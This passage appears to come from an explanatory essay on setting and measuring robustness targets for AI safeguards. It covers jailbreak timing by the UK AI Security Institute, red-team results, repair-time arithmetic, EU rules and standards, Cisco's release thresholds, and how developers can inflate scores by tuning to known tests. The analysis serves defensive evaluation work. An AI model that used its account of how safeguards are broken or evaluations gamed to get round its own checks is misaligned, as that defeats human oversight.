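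Ziegler's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (2022) is more pessimistic than the original paper. Ziegler concedes that the project fell well short of its goal and suspects that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the contractors' style of attack. The contractors had instructions to push the classifier's score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text, so they mostly produced borderline cases. After publication, a member of the team spent about 40 minutes constructing a blatant failure, in which a character's eyes explode and he dies. The classifier gave it a 0.10% probability of being injurious.

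The 26 minutes therefore measure how long it takes to find any failure, including an ambiguous one. Someone who cares only about severe failures needs a separate measurement, using attackers who have a reason to look for severe ones.

### Expert time

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, applies a similar measure to commercial language models. The institute's experts look for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests. They record how long it takes to get the model to answer such requests about as accurately as a similar model with no safeguards.

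In tests on requests about biological misuse, one model took 10 minutes to break and another, released six months later, took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The increase came after several companies introduced extra safeguards. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. Some recent models still failed against basic, widely available attacks, and the safeguards were often much weaker for requests unrelated to biology.

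The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute later needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for malicious cyber requests to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. This result does not continue the increase, but it does not show a decline either, because the type of request differs.

The time taken by a single search is also only a rough estimate of the average. If every hour of work has the same chance of producing a break, one search that takes 7 hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of only 2.3 hours. A target such as "at least 40 hours of expert work" therefore needs testing by several independent teams, along with a description of their skills and tools.

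Expert time measures how long the first break takes, and later attackers may need much less time. In the 10-minute result, for example, the tester found and applied a vulnerability that was already public. A jailbreak that takes an expert 7 hours to develop could take a novice minutes to copy once somebody publishes it. The expert's 7 hours then matter only if the developer can stop the jailbreak from working.

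### Detection and repair

Let S be the average time attackers need to find a new break, and R the time from its first use until the developer has repaired it. If attackers start a new search after each repair, the share of time during which a working attack exists is

R ÷ (S + R).

If finding an attack takes S = 7 hours and repair takes R = 48 hours, a working attack exists 87% of the time. Reducing R to 1 hour lowers this to 12.5%. If ten attackers search independently and share what they find, S falls to about 0.7 hours, and a working attack exists 59% of the time even with one-hour repairs.

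R has to include the time before anyone notices the attack. A developer who takes a week to detect a break and an hour to fix it has an R of 169 hours. Testers can estimate detection time by running known attacks on the system without warning the team that monitors it.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes regression tests that check whether earlier jailbreaks still fail and a round-the-clock team that responds to new ones, but it gives no maximum repair time. Developers of models with public parameters cannot make an enforceable promise about repair time, because they do not control the copies that other people run. The UK AI Security Institute notes that users of such models can remove refusal training and switch off separate filters with few resources.

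### Matching the target to the harm

If a harm is small and reversible, such as a spam message in an inbox, the average loss is a reasonable basis for a target:

expected loss = attempts × success rate × damage per success.

Suppose a shop's assistant receives 10,000 fraudulent refund requests a day and grants 1% of them. If the shop loses $20 on each refund, it loses $2,000 a day. A limit on the success rate at a fixed attack budget controls this loss, provided that the test attacks resemble those in use. A limit on repair time also helps, because criminals will repeat any request that works. The shop may also be able to recover some of the money.

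For confidential files, the chance of success within K attempts is more suitable, because one leak may cause the whole loss and a repair does not make the files secret again. K should reflect how many attempts the attacker can make before someone notices. Practice the attacker does in private should be counted in the time and computing budget instead.

If a successful attack could lead to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon, the target has to limit the chance that any attacker succeeds over the whole period of use. Repairing the model after the first success can prevent further ones, but it comes too late to stop the first. Verifying this limit by sampling soon requires an impossible number of trials, as the table's last row shows. The expert time needed for a successful attack is easier to measure, and requiring a minimum can exclude less capable attackers.

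However, the expert time needed for a jailbreak cannot justify releasing a system if someone is willing to spend that time and the failure would be catastrophic. The developer also needs protections that still work after a jailbreak, such as restricting who can use the dangerous capability or removing it from the model. The UK AI Security Institute expects strong safeguards on the most capable models only to delay the point at which harmful uses become cheap and widespread, giving society time to prepare.

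### What laws, standards and companies require

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, but it sets no numerical target. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, the article applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I.

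The appropriate robustness target depends on the kind of failure. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) distinguishes errors caused by adversaries from those caused by ordinary changes in the data, such as a shift in the population a system serves. This is again the difference between the worst case and the average case, so evidence of one kind of robustness is not evidence of the other.

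European standards bodies are working on more detailed guidance. *prEN 18282*, a draft from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), covers cybersecurity for high-risk systems and lists adversarial examples among the attacks that developers may need to prevent, detect and respond to. ISS's *naSRPS EN 18282:2026* (2026), the Serbian adoption of the same draft, is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure meets "a given vulnerability-related goal". This wording allows different goals for different systems, and the scope statement sets neither an attack success rate nor an attacker's budget. The draft is not yet final; DIN (2026), the German standards body, published it in May and took public comments until 15 July.

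OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, also use a general standard. *Path to Astra* concludes that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no attack success rate at which OpenAI would have refused to release the model. The framework is more precise about when strong safeguards become necessary than about how strong they must be. It states in detail which cyber abilities count as critical, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

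OpenAI's tests are more specific than its release standard. In one, an attacker adapts over several turns of conversation, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. OpenAI reports the result for different values of n. To turn this test into a target, OpenAI would need to choose n and a minimum pass rate before seeing the results.

Cisco proposes actual numbers. According to SC Media, its researchers recommend that developers:

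- hold a release if the attack success rate rises by more than 3 percentage points for the most effective techniques or the most vulnerable types of content
- review a model by hand if its success rates for single prompts and conversations differ by more than 15 points.

Both thresholds apply to differences between success rates rather than to the rates themselves. If a technique's success rate rises from 80% to 82%, the release can go ahead, but a rise from 1% to 5% stops it. A model that fails 70% of the time on single prompts and 80% in conversation also avoids the manual review. The thresholds can detect a model that has become worse or has an uneven defence, but a buyer would still need an upper limit on the success rate.

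The 3-point rule also needs large samples. Suppose a technique succeeds 20% of the time, and the developer tests the old and new models on separate sets of 200 prompts. Even if the models are equally robust, the measured rate will rise by more than 3 points in about 23% of comparisons. With about 1,400 prompts per model, this happens about 2.5% of the time.

### Tuning to the test

Once a target refers to a known test, developers can improve their score without making the system much safer. The most direct way is to train on the test's attacks. Testing many versions of a model and picking the one with the best score has a similar effect. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions, all with a true attack success rate of 5%, and tests each on a different random sample of 200 attacks. The best version will have a measured rate of about 2.5% on average, through luck alone. If the developer tested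 that version again on new attacks, the expected rate would be 5%.

The choice of attacks can also make progress look larger than it is. OpenAI explains that the attacks in its fixed jailbreak test came from programs instructed to break earlier GPT models. Those models do worse on the test partly because its attacks were aimed at them. A fairer comparison would give attackers the same budget to search for new jailbreaks against each model.

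#### Withheld attacks

Developers can withhold some attacks from training and use them only for testing. Half of the prompts in OpenAI's fixed test come from an attacker that did not supply training data, and its conversational attackers were not used in training either. If a model does much better against familiar attackers than withheld ones, it has probably learned features of the training attacks. Similar results against both are encouraging, but the withheld attackers may still share strategies with the others because the same company built them.

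Withheld attacks also become less useful with repeated use. A developer who receives a score after every change can gradually adjust the model to the attacks without seeing them. The evaluator can slow this down by limiting the number of submissions, reporting only whether the model passed, and replacing the attacks regularly.

#### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has less reason than a developer to stop searching for attacks when the result looks good. Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra with 1,810 selected prompt injections and estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The drop supports OpenAI's claim of progress, though OpenAI published the results and the attacks were static.

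The evaluator also needs access to the system that customers will use. After the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI changed them several times. The Decoder reports that the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. A target should therefore apply to the exact combination of model, filters and settings that the developer releases.

#### Repeated tests

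New models need new tests, even when they are more capable. In data from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. New filters, tools or permissions can also create weaknesses that earlier tests could not reveal.

Old tests can also become too easy. OpenAI retired two prompt-injection tests because recent models had almost perfect scores. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an earlier change, in which the company replaced a standard jailbreak benchmark with attackers that adapt during a conversation. Such changes make scores harder to compare over time, so developers should run both the old and new tests on at least one model.

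A re-test should repeat the old attacks and search for new ones. Repeating the old attacks checks whether earlier repairs still work, but a developer can pass this part by blocking each known jailbreak individually. Only the new search, given the same time, compute and number of attempts as before, can show whether the system has become harder to break.
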